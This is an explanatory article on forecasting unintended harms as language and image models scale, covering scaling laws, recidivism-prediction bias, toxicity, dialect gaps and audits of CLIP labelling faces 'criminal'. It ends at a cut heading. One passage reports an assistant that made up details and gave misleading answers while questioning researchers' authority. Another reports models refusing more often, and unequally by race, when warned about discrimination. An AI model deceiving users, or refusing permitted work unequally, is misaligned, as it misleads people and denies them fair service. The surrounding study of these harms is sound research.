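# Forecasting unintended harms that appear as AI models scale

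## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of scale

In 2020, the company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model (a program that produces text). When researchers had it complete analogies about religious groups, it made associations that OpenAI had not set out to build in. It paired "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%, according to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021).

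Forecasting these harms means estimating, before a company trains or releases a model, what unintended damage it will do. Forecasts are needed because developers make models larger to improve performance, and more than once a larger model has also done something harmful that smaller ones did not. Small models are cheap to test, but *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, warns that their faults may not reliably show what a large model will do.

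"Scale" has two meanings here, and a harm can appear as either kind grows. Model scale is the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Deployment scale is the number of people, queries and decisions that a released model handles. Suppose a model discloses a stranger's phone number in one answer out of a million. A tester who tries a thousand queries will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the same model will disclose about ten phone numbers a day once it answers ten million queries a day. Other harms arise only across many users, such as public debate growing more uniform because so many people write with the same model.

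The two kinds of scale tend to rise together, since the newest and largest models often attract the most users. Someone who notices more complaints after a big release can't tell from the complaints alone whether the model got worse or more people are using it.

### Training, benchmarks and scaling laws

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Pretraining repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

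Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model assigns a probability to "chocolate" given the first three words. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. The model's loss is the average penalty over many tokens, and lower is better. This scoring rewards accurate imitation of text, whatever the text contains.

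Post-training turns this predictor into a product. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare models. MMLU is a language-understanding test on which blind guessing earns 25%. Other benchmarks measure harms. StereoSet measures references to stereotypes of race, gender, religion and profession, and RealToxicityPrompts supplies snippets of real internet text so that testers can check whether a model continues them with abuse. The scoring rule needs as much scrutiny as the model, because a toxicity score partly reflects the errors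 of the software that detects toxic language. Weidinger and colleagues note that such software wrongly flags African American English more often than other English.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of models at several scales and then use to predict the loss of a bigger one. For computing power C it has the form

L(C) = a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, and a and b are constants that come out of the fit. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put b at about 0.050 for models that make the best use of their computing budget. Their constants give a loss of about 2.66 for one petaflop-day (a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, running for a day), 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. In terms of probability, a loss of 2.66 is what a model would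 get by giving every correct token about 7%, and 2.11 corresponds to about 12%. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the computing power.

This law is useful for forecasting because it becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, log L = log a − b·log C. A developer can draw the line from two small models, use a dozen to check whether it is straight, and then read off the loss of a model a thousand times larger before paying for it. In the 2020 data, the line held while computing power grew 100-million-fold. The gains shrink, however, if a developer adds parameters without adding data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall and treats any such law as a local empirical fit whose slope can differ between regimes.

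Loss measures how well a model predicts text and includes no term for whom the text insults. Forecasting harm therefore requires a second curve that plots a measure of harm against scale. The mathematics above does not guarantee that this curve will be straight, smooth or even rising.

### Which harms count as unintended

An unintended harm is damage to people that neither the developer nor the user set out to cause. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to "unplanned, undesirable harms", and leaves out intentional harm. Weidinger and colleagues sort 21 risks into six areas, one of which is malicious use. That area would include a swindler who has a chatbot write scam messages. Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab,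 caused unintended harm when it disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

A harm is unintended if nobody aimed to cause it, whether or not someone is to blame. A developer who knowingly releases a biased model can therefore still cause an unintended harm. Separating unintended harm from misuse is practical because misuse depends on what hostile people decide to try, and they change their methods when defences improve. To forecast misuse, a forecaster would have to predict those people as well as the model.

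When unintended harm falls on a group, it can take quite different forms:

- Unfair treatment arises when a model helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. Amazon tried to build a tool to rank job applicants, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected that penalty and the tool still favoured men, because the company's past hiring had favoured them. Amazon gave the project up.
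- Demeaning output includes GPT-3's analogies about Muslims. Some of it is invisible in any single answer. If a model pairs female names with passive verbs more often than male names, no one sentence is objectionable, and the stereotype shows only across many samples.
- Worse service means that a product works less well for some people. Commercial speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft did worse with speakers of African American English than with white Americans. Users sometimes hide this kind of failure by changing how they speak or write to suit the machine.

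Each of these needs its own measurement, and reducing one can make another worse. Weidinger and colleagues point out that efforts to reduce toxic speech can lower a model's performance for some social groups. A forecast that "bias" will go up or down is therefore nearly impossible to check unless the forecaster specifies which kind.

### Four questions a forecast can answer

A forecast of harm can predict whether the harm will appear, at what scale or date, how often it will occur, and whom it will affect. A method can predict one of these well and be useless for the others.

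A forecast of whether a harm will appear has a yes-or-no outcome, and the forecaster has to name the model, the harm and the score that counts as "yes" in advance. One correct forecast proves little. The record must also include false alarms, because someone who predicts every harm for every model will never miss one. Forecasts given as probabilities can be checked more strictly, since about 70% of the harms that a forecaster rated at 70% should appear. A "no" is harder to confirm than a "yes" because testers may have missed a harm by not looking for it.

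A forecast of scale or date predicts the onset, the point at which the harm first passes a stated level. The forecast is correct if the onset falls within the range it gave, such as 10 to 30 billion parameters. That range must also be narrow enough that the onset could have fallen outside it.

A forecast can be right about the scale at which a harm will appear and still be years wrong about the date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then, after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. A further drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and under eight months at the new one. A forecaster who correctly predicted that a harm would appear after that drop, but used the old trend to date it, would have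 put it nearly four years too late.

Raw size is also an imperfect axis. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed budget, better data gave the equivalent of 12 times the computing power, and better model designs gave the equivalent of 3.7 times. An onset stated only in computing power can therefore go out of date as data and model designs improve.

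Multiplying the rate of a harm by the number of queries gives the expected count once people use the model. If one query in 100,000 gets a harmful answer, a million queries should produce about ten, and if the queries are independent, the count will nearly always fall between 4 and 17. The forecast is correct if the actual count falls within a similar margin. That count has to come from real use rather than the test set, because the public asks things that the testers never thought of.

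An average can hide who is harmed. A system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people as fraudsters might flag 0.5% of a majority that makes up nine tenths of them and 5.5% of the remaining tenth. The false positive rate ratio, which states how many times more often one group is wrongly flagged than another, is then 11. A forecast of 1% would be accurate but would miss the minority's higher error rate, which matters most to them. A forecast of this kind of harm is correct if it names the group and the direction and rough size of the gap, and separate measurements for each group confirm it.

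Naming the group in advance is itself hard. Stereotypes vary by place (caste underlies discrimination in India, for example, but not everywhere), and Weidinger and colleagues observe that developers of a general model often don't yet know which products will use it or which communities those products will affect.

### Predictable averages and unpredictable particulars

Ganguli and colleagues make the general case for pessimism about these questions. They argue that a large model's average loss is highly predictable from the resources used to train it, but its specific abilities, the inputs it will receive and the outputs it will give are not. They compare this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day.

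Loss is an average over a very large and varied body of text. If one kind of question makes up a millionth of that text, the model's loss on it can fall from 5 (very poor) to 0 (perfect), and the overall loss will fall by only 0.000005, which is too small to see on a chart. An ability can therefore appear suddenly, as some forms of arithmetic did, while the scaling law still fits the overall loss well.

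Inputs are also hard to predict. The makers of AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 to run a fantasy role-playing game, but the model kept its other abilities, and players found that with the right wording they could get it to discuss any topic. Outputs are unpredictable even when the input is fixed. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to say something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems, with details it had made up. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority. In their experiments on predicting reoffending and on toxic text, larger models did worse on the main measures of harm.

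A company can estimate in advance how much a given investment will lower a model's loss, which makes large training runs look like a safe bet. But it can't predict the model's specific behaviors, so it learns about many of the problems after release.

The mechanism is convincing, and later events fit it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared yardstick across AI developers, which makes sense only if average loss is still informative. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, where the score is a single number summarising results on many general benchmarks. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's chart that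 no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. His comment appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

But the 2022 paper's own data don't fully support the claim that specific abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". Ganguli and colleagues had language models guess how people would rate films, and the typical error fell smoothly with size, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. They extended the curve and concluded that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system, which had an error of 0.82. This forecast covers only one narrow task, but it is useful because it suggests that scaling up a language model to match that system isn't worth trying. In their experience, abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks, though not a tiny one. People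 have to find out separately for each harm whether it changes smoothly or abruptly with scale.

Ganguli and colleagues write that harmful abilities may emerge in large models that smaller ones lack. They do not make the much stronger claim that every gain in scale brings a new harm, which is best treated as a hypothesis. To test it, "new" has to mean a harm that was below a stated level in the smaller model and above it in the larger one. Language models memorise more of their training data as they grow, for example, which makes an existing privacy problem worse without adding a new one. Testers also have to hold deployment scale fixed and search both models equally hard, because the bigger release usually gets more attention. Finally, they have to count the harms that disappear as models grow, since counting only new harms will seem to confirm the hypothesis whatever happens.

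## How a larger model comes to do a harm nobody intended

Developers train large language models in much the same way as small ones, so a larger model can cause new harms even if its developers' aims haven't changed. It can gain an ability that does damage when people use it. It can imitate its training text more closely, including its prejudices. It can also improve on average while a small group gets worse results or falls further behind everyone else.

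### An ability nobody set out to build

Courts and parole boards across the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. One such product, COMPAS, uses 137 facts about the defendant and their criminal record, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what later happened to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. ProPublica called the software biased, and its maker, Northpointe, disputed that.

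Ganguli and colleagues used ProPublica's data to test whether language models trained on general text could make the same predictions. They think nobody should use a language model for this, and they chose the task because the harm would be obvious. Their prompt, which came from an earlier experiment on human participants, gave a defendant's sex, age, charge and previous offences and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. A second version also gave the defendant's race. Before each question, the researchers gave the model 50 other randomly chosen cases with their true outcomes. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and repeated the test on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

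Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model was nearly as accurate as COMPAS. But the ratio of the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants also began to rise at about 12 billion parameters.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Black defendants wrongly flagged | White defendants wrongly flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 45% | 24% | 1.92 |
| Largest model, prompt without race | 63% | – | – | 1.5 |
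| Largest model, prompt with race | 63% | 30% | 12.6% | 2.21 |

The two rates in the bottom row give a ratio of about 2.4, so the paper's figure of 2.21 is best treated as approximate. This model wrongly flagged fewer people of either race than COMPAS did, but it must have missed more people who went on to reoffend, since it was less accurate overall. Adding race to the prompt did not significantly change the model's accuracy but made its mistakes considerably more unequal, which is the most troubling result in the experiment.

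A system can have a ratio above 1 even if it treats similar people alike. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the objection that comparisons of false positive rates must account for how common reoffending is in each group. Suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, or 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600, or 27%. The ratio is 1.5, the same as the largest model's without race, even though flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups.

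This weakens the case that scale made the model prejudiced, but it doesn't help the people the model wrongly flags. The rearrest figures may also reflect whom the police choose to arrest. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that such datasets contain many errors and biases, and that no algorithm can be fair by every statistical measure at once. They found no clear trend with model size when they compared accuracy for Black and white defendants. They also caution that comparisons with COMPAS will stay imprecise as long as its workings are secret.

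The objection also suggests that part of this harm was predictable. A model that can't do the task makes errors that have little to do with a defendant's record. Once it learns what predicts rearrest, its false positives will tend to fall on the group with more recorded rearrests. Anyone who knew the history of COMPAS could have guessed which group that would be. It would have been much harder to guess that a text predictor could do the task at all, a point Ganguli and colleagues stress as much as the bias.

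The model could have picked up bias from the 50 solved cases as well as from its training text, and the researchers suspect both. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo on 1,000 of the same defendants, without any solved cases. The models' accuracy was on average within two percentage points of COMPAS's, so the ability doesn't depend on examples. All three predicted more reoffending than took place, and the excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, a group that the earlier comparison of Black and white defendants left out. The three models differ in much more than size, so the study can't isolate the effect of scale.

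### Closer imitation of the training text

Mallari and colleagues also found that the models' answers matched the majority view of untrained human participants 83% to 87% of the time, but COMPAS only 60% to 67% of the time. Models trained on human writing could plausibly have absorbed human assumptions about crime. Pretraining rewards accurate imitation of any text, so a model that predicts an insult where the training text often has one will get a lower loss than a model that doesn't. Larger models capture more of these patterns.

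Ganguli and colleagues tested part of this by measuring toxicity, which they define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. They took 1,000 snippets from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and had models of various sizes continue each one 25 times. An automatic detector scored every continuation between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted a linear regression on model size and whether the snippet was toxic, to separate their effects. Toxicity rose smoothly and significantly with model size. They note that another team had recently seen a very similar trend.

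The result shows that the score increases, but it is little guide to how much harm people would notice. Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear how the increase would affect a reader's impression, and people often disagree about texts with the same score. Such detectors are also known to be biased against some groups, and the texts they score are short, so they can be misread without their context. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, give the example of "They should all be killed", which sounds like a threat until one reads the sentence before it, about experiments with a bug.

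The regression also estimates a single effect of model size for all the snippets, so it doesn't show whether larger models became nastier only when they continued text that was already nasty, as closer imitation would predict, or also without provocation, which would be worse for ordinary users.

A better test of imitation is to change the training text. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, at four sizes from 11 million to 110 million parameters. They trained some models on Wikipedia, some on a broad sample of the web and some on both. They gave the models unfinished sentences about roughly 50 groups, such as Muslims and elderly people, and scored the suggested words for negative sentiment.

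Negative completions generally increased with size, and they were worst in the models trained on the web. Gender stereotypes about jobs grew slightly with size in models trained on Wikipedia but seemed to shrink in models trained on the web. The training texts help explain both results. The web sample was more negative about nearly every group, while Wikipedia linked some jobs, such as professor, more strongly with men. The largest of these models was nearly 500 times smaller than the largest that Ganguli and colleagues tested, so the numbers may not apply to larger models. But the study suggests that a forecaster who knows a model's size but not its training data could be wrong even about whether a bias will grow or shrink with size.

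Concern about the training text is older than these experiments. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote at a time when the largest language models had gone from 340 million parameters to 1.6 trillion in about two years. (A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without any grasp of their meaning.) It was easy to imagine that a dataset as big as the web must represent everyone. They argued that it doesn't, because people drop out at every stage:

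- Young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of the internet.
- The training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.
- Harassment makes the big sites less welcoming to many groups, and web crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where some of those people write instead.
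- Filters then remove more. One widely used dataset left out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so lost text from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves.

Bender and colleagues concluded that web datasets over-represent dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, and that models trained on them can amplify the harm those views cause. They wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

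The paper did not measure bias at different model sizes. It gives good reason to doubt that more data will remove prejudice, which is a weaker claim than saying prejudice grows with scale. The figures on who writes web text are solid, but the claim that this text is more bigoted than the general population is an inference from them. The argument is also mainly about pretraining, and developers now use post-training to suppress some of what a model learned there.

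A later result partly supports the doubt about data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained to match images with text. Increasing the number of training examples from 10 billion to 100 billion did not weaken the models' association between gender and occupation, but it did help with languages that have little training data and narrowed differences in performance between groups.

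### An average that hides a small group

A developer who watches a model's loss closely can still miss a harm to a small number of people. Suppose that 2% of the test text is in a minority dialect. A larger model lowers the loss on the other 98% from 3.00 to 2.90 but raises the loss on the dialect from 3.50 to 3.70. The average loss before and after is:

0.98 × 3.00 + 0.02 × 3.50 = 3.01

0.98 × 2.90 + 0.02 × 3.70 ≈ 2.92

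This looks like ordinary progress on a scaling chart. The loss on the dialect could have risen to 8.40 before the average stopped falling. At that loss, the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 0.02%, down from 3% at the start, and would be useless to anyone who writes in the dialect.

Actual gaps tend to be less dramatic. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three datasets and measured the loss separately for different kinds of text. They assumed that each kind follows its own scaling law, and divided the law for the text of interest by the law for a baseline:

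G(F) = γ·F^Δβ

Here F is computing power, G is the ratio of the two losses, γ sets the ratio's starting level, and Δβ is the improvement rate of the baseline minus that of the other text. If Δβ is positive, the other text improves more slowly and the relative gap widens. With a Δβ of 0.01, a hundredfold increase in computing power would raise the ratio by about 5%.

The models' performance across academic subjects converged as computing power increased. On one of the datasets, the models with the least computing power were 29% worse at humanities questions than at science and engineering questions, and a hundred times more computing power brought the difference within 5%. Among regional varieties of English, some caught up with American English, some fell further behind and some kept the same distance. The models improved faster on varieties from places with more English speakers online,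 with a correlation of 0.82 or higher on all three datasets.

This harm comes mostly from unequal improvement. Two more recent tests are consistent with this. In *CultureForest* (2026), larger models knew more about cultural norms, but the gap between the best and worst regions did not shrink. In *BenchMAX* (2025), the larger of two models had the smaller gap between English and other languages only slightly more than half the time.

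Performance can also decline outright when developers add languages to a multilingual model without making it bigger. The languages compete for the model's parameters, and performance can drop in all of them, usually most in those with the least text. More parameters should ease that competition, so this is a danger of scaling up the data alone. *Language Model Scaling Laws and Zero-Sum Learning* proposes a related mechanism within a single training run, in which the adjustments that would improve different tokens come to oppose one another, so progress on some tokens reduces progress on others.

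One remedy is to model results on individual test items instead of relying on the average. Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues recommend this in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, arguing that heavy summarising is a major source of error in scaling predictions. A forecaster could then group the items by dialect or region, if the test set has enough items from each group.

### When one measure cannot represent everyone

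Separate curves for each group still assume that every group wants the same thing from a model. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, reject that assumption. A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with one accent fails by a standard that everybody shares. They are more interested in cases where communities disagree about what a good answer is. Their argument has four steps:

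1. The score a model gets depends on whose data the test set contains.
2. The number of communities in the data grows as datasets and user bases grow.
3. Different communities can have incompatible standards for judging a model.
4. The risk that a single metric misjudges the model for some community therefore grows with scale.

There is good evidence that scores depend on the test data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that realistic changes to the validation data or the task can alter a scaling relationship so much that the original formula no longer fits. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) kept the models the same and enlarged the test sets. Measured accuracy fell in some languages and held steady or rose slightly in others.

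If the data are a random sample, a larger dataset should include more communities. A community that writes one page in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000 pages, and is almost certain to appear in a sample of 100,000. But web data are not a random sample, and Diaz and Madaio note that people who rely on radio, or who speak a language with little text online, may not appear at all. A bigger problem for the argument is that most benchmarks have a fixed size, so enlarging the training set does not add communities to the test. The argument works better for a product on the market, where new users bring new expectations and the company judges the model by how those users behave.

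Disagreement about values undermines a scaling law only if it reverses a ranking, so that one community finds the larger model better and another finds it worse. Diaz and Madaio cite a survey in which millions of people, across 233 countries and territories, differed over whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They also cite research showing that annotators from different demographic groups disagree about what counts as hate speech. These findings show that people disagree, but surveys of people's values don't establish that communities would rank a larger and a smaller model in opposite orders.

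The claim that the risk grows with scale has the weakest support. Diaz and Madaio point to larger language models that were more toxic, less truthful or worse on a test of bias, and to image models that more often labelled Black people's faces as criminal after training on a larger dataset. Each result comes from applying one fixed measure to everybody. This is evidence that some harms grow with scale, but not that communities' standards conflict more often.

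Research on inverse scaling, including the Inverse Scaling Prize (a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse), has the same limitation here, because it varies the task but does not address who decides what counts as doing well. In a proper test, several communities would choose their own measures, and researchers would plot scores on each one against model size. Diaz and Madaio call for this kind of work but do not test their claims.

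A larger model might also reduce the conflict by giving different answers to different people. That would help with a writing assistant, which can adapt to each user, but much less with a content filter, which has to apply one rule to a post that several communities will read.

### Why a larger model may do less harm

Scaling a model can also reduce harm. A small model often relies on crude shortcuts, such as treating any sentence with the word "gay" in it as abusive, while a larger model has the capacity to learn what abuse looks like. Larger models are also generally better at following instructions, so telling them to avoid bias is more likely to work.

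The evidence for the point about shortcuts is fairly good. Ali and colleagues took the same BERT models that had learned more negative associations at larger sizes and trained them further to detect toxic comments. The larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, and the differences between groups narrowed, whichever text the models were first trained on. So a model can learn more negative associations and still make fairer decisions on a particular task. But models of every size still wrongly flagged unusually many sentences with words such as "gay", "queer" and "homosexual", probably because those words appeared so often in the toxic examples used for the extra training.

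There is less evidence on how a model's size affects whether it follows instructions. Mallari and colleagues repeated their reoffending test with an added warning that discrimination is illegal and that the model must ignore characteristics such as race. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, predicted far fewer reoffenders and became less accurate in almost every version of the test. Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion, became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black and Hispanic ones. The warning also made the models refuse to answer more often, and high refusal rates were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. A comparison of three models from three developers can't show how size affects obedience to such an instruction, but the 90-billion-parameter model's poor result is a reason not to assume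 that size alone ensures it.

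## Whether harm to minority groups grows with model size

Scale can make a model more or less harmful to minority groups, so only measurement can show the net effect. The results most often cited as evidence of growing harm come from image models, including some that Diaz and Madaio mention. These models labelled Black people's faces "criminal" more often after training on a larger dataset.

### An audit of models that label faces

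Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared models with the same design and 428 million parameters but different training data in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*. One model was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and another on LAION-2B-en, which has about 2.3 billion. The audit therefore tests the effect of more data, which is only one part of model scale.

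The test photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, which shows 597 people who agreed to take part and stated their own race and gender. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression in front of a white background, so nothing in the pictures suggests a crime.

The models follow the design of CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches images with text. Such a model turns an image into a list of numbers, turns a sentence into another list, and computes how closely the two point in the same direction. This similarity runs from −1 to 1. The researchers compared every face with eight sentences such as "A photo of a criminal". The labels were human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. The score for label j is

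S(j) = exp(100·c(j)) / [exp(100·c(1)) + … + exp(100·c(8))]

where c(j) is the similarity between the face and that label's sentence. The eight scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

With the larger dataset, the mean score for "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women. The share of Black men whose top label was "criminal" rose from 14% to 77%, and the share of Black women from 21% to 41%. The share of all faces whose top label was "human being" fell from 19% to 9%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would have concluded that the model had improved.

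The improvement did not require the harm, though. The audit also included OpenAI's own CLIP model, which has the same design and learned from 400 million private image-text pairs. It scored 75.3% on ImageNet, practically the same as the model with the larger public dataset, but its top label was "criminal" for only 20% of Black men and 22% of Black women. (It was hardly a fair model, since it gave 87% of all the faces one of the seven insulting labels.)

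The two public datasets differ in content as well as size. Birhane and colleagues ran hate-detection software on samples of the captions, 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. The share rated hateful rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. They report an increase of about 12%, because they cautiously compare the top of the smaller dataset's error margin with the bottom of the larger's. Comparing the two percentages directly gives 15%.

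One likely reason is that LAION, the group that built both datasets, relaxed its filter. It discarded image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.30 for the smaller dataset, but only those below 0.28 for the larger one. Nearly 30% of the larger dataset also consists of duplicates. The datasets therefore differ in more than size. Still, five more hateful captions in every 10,000 seem unlikely to explain the whole jump. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other training details, such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data, probably mattered too.

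They also point out that the problem could reinforce itself, because dataset builders use models of this kind as filters. For four of the Black faces shown in the paper, the similarity with "A photo of a criminal" was below 0.28 in the model trained on less data and above it in the model trained on more. A filter that used the model trained on more data, with a cutoff of 0.28, would therefore have kept those pictures if they had appeared online with that caption, and the next model would have learned from them.

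### More data, opposite effects

A follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), makes it harder to treat the result as a law of scale. It repeated the test on 14 models, which are versions of five designs. Only three designs have versions trained on both datasets. Two of these have about 150 million parameters, and the third is the 428-million-parameter design from the first audit.

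The extra data made the large model much more likely to label men "criminal" and the small models mostly less likely to. This table gives the share of men whose top label was "criminal" after training on 400 million pairs and on about 2 billion. The ratios are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Parameters | Black men | White men | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99% → 80% | 89% → 33% | 1.1 → 2.4 |
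| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89% → 49% | 63% → 27% | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 12% → 77% | 8% → 61% | 1.5 → 1.3 |

In the small models, more data made the "criminal" label less common for Black men, but the label fell proportionally more for white men, so the relative gap grew. In the large model, more data made the label far more common for everyone, and the relative gap shrank. More data therefore reduced harm in the small models and increased it in the large one if harm is measured by how many Black men get the label, but the result is reversed if harm is measured by the relative gap.

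The table also shows no steady effect of model size. With the smaller dataset, the large model gave the "criminal" label to far fewer Black men than either small model did. With the larger dataset, its rate was about the same as one small model's and well above the other's. The two small models have almost the same number of parameters and differ in how finely they divide an image, yet with 2 billion pairs their rates are 30 percentage points apart. A forecaster who had tested only the small models would have predicted that more data would lower the large model's rate, and would have been badly wrong.

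Public accounts of the follow-up left out this complication. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the study with the general claim that a larger training dataset makes a model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but this is true only of the large model.

Two other studies bear on why more web data doesn't remove prejudice. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, ran face-analysis software on about 80,000 faces from the English and multilingual parts of the LAION collection. In both parts, White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces and men were the majority. Adding a couple of billion captions in other languages had barely changed the mix of people. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the snap judgements people make about character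 from faces. CLIP models trained on larger datasets tended to match the human pattern of judgements more closely. This fits the idea that more data produces closer imitation, although a model that matches human prejudice more closely won't necessarily produce any particular insult more often.

### What a forced choice measures

The most serious objection to both audits is that they offer only eight labels, seven of which are insults. A model's scores for these labels have to add up to 1 even if none of them suits the face, and there is no option such as "none of these" or "a man in a grey T-shirt".

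The factor of 100 in the formula also turns tiny differences in similarity into large differences in score. Suppose only two labels are in contention. If the similarity for "criminal" goes from 0.01 below that for "suspicious person" to 0.01 above it, the score for "criminal" rises from 0.27 to 0.73. This shift of 0.02, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, is enough to produce a jump like the one in the first audit.

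The follow-up's own figures suggest that something like this happened. In the large model, the share of Black men whose top label was "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points when the data grew, while the share labeled "suspicious person" fell by 65 and the share labeled "human being" rose by 1. One insulting label replaced another, and the total share of insulting labels hardly changed. "Criminal" is arguably worse, but the headline figure wrongly implies that the model rarely gave these men insulting labels before the data grew.

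The groups that lost the "human being" label were mostly women. Its share fell by 56 percentage points for white women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women, and it rose by 50 for Asian men. White women contributed more than any other group to the overall drop from 19% to 9%. The drop is a failure of the model, but it does not fit well with the claim that more data dehumanised Black people in particular.

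Birhane and colleagues concede much of this. They write that anyone could flip the results by changing the labels, replacing "human being" with a synonym, rewording the sentence or picking another design. They reply that they made no such choices, and that the bias still appeared when they took seven of the labels word for word from OpenAI's own bias test, ran the standard example code and used unusually clean photographs. This is a fair reply to a charge of cherry-picking, but a measure this fragile still can't support a curve of harm against model size, which a forecaster would need.

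The audits do agree with other work on one point, which is that models rarely give people non-human labels. Many tests have looked for this error since 2015, when Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. The follow-up found scores close to zero for the animal labels in every model. In *DataComp* (2023), a project to compare image-text datasets, the models' chance of giving a face a non-human label was at most 0.1% for any subgroup. The label "criminal", however, was common.

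### Prejudice against a dialect

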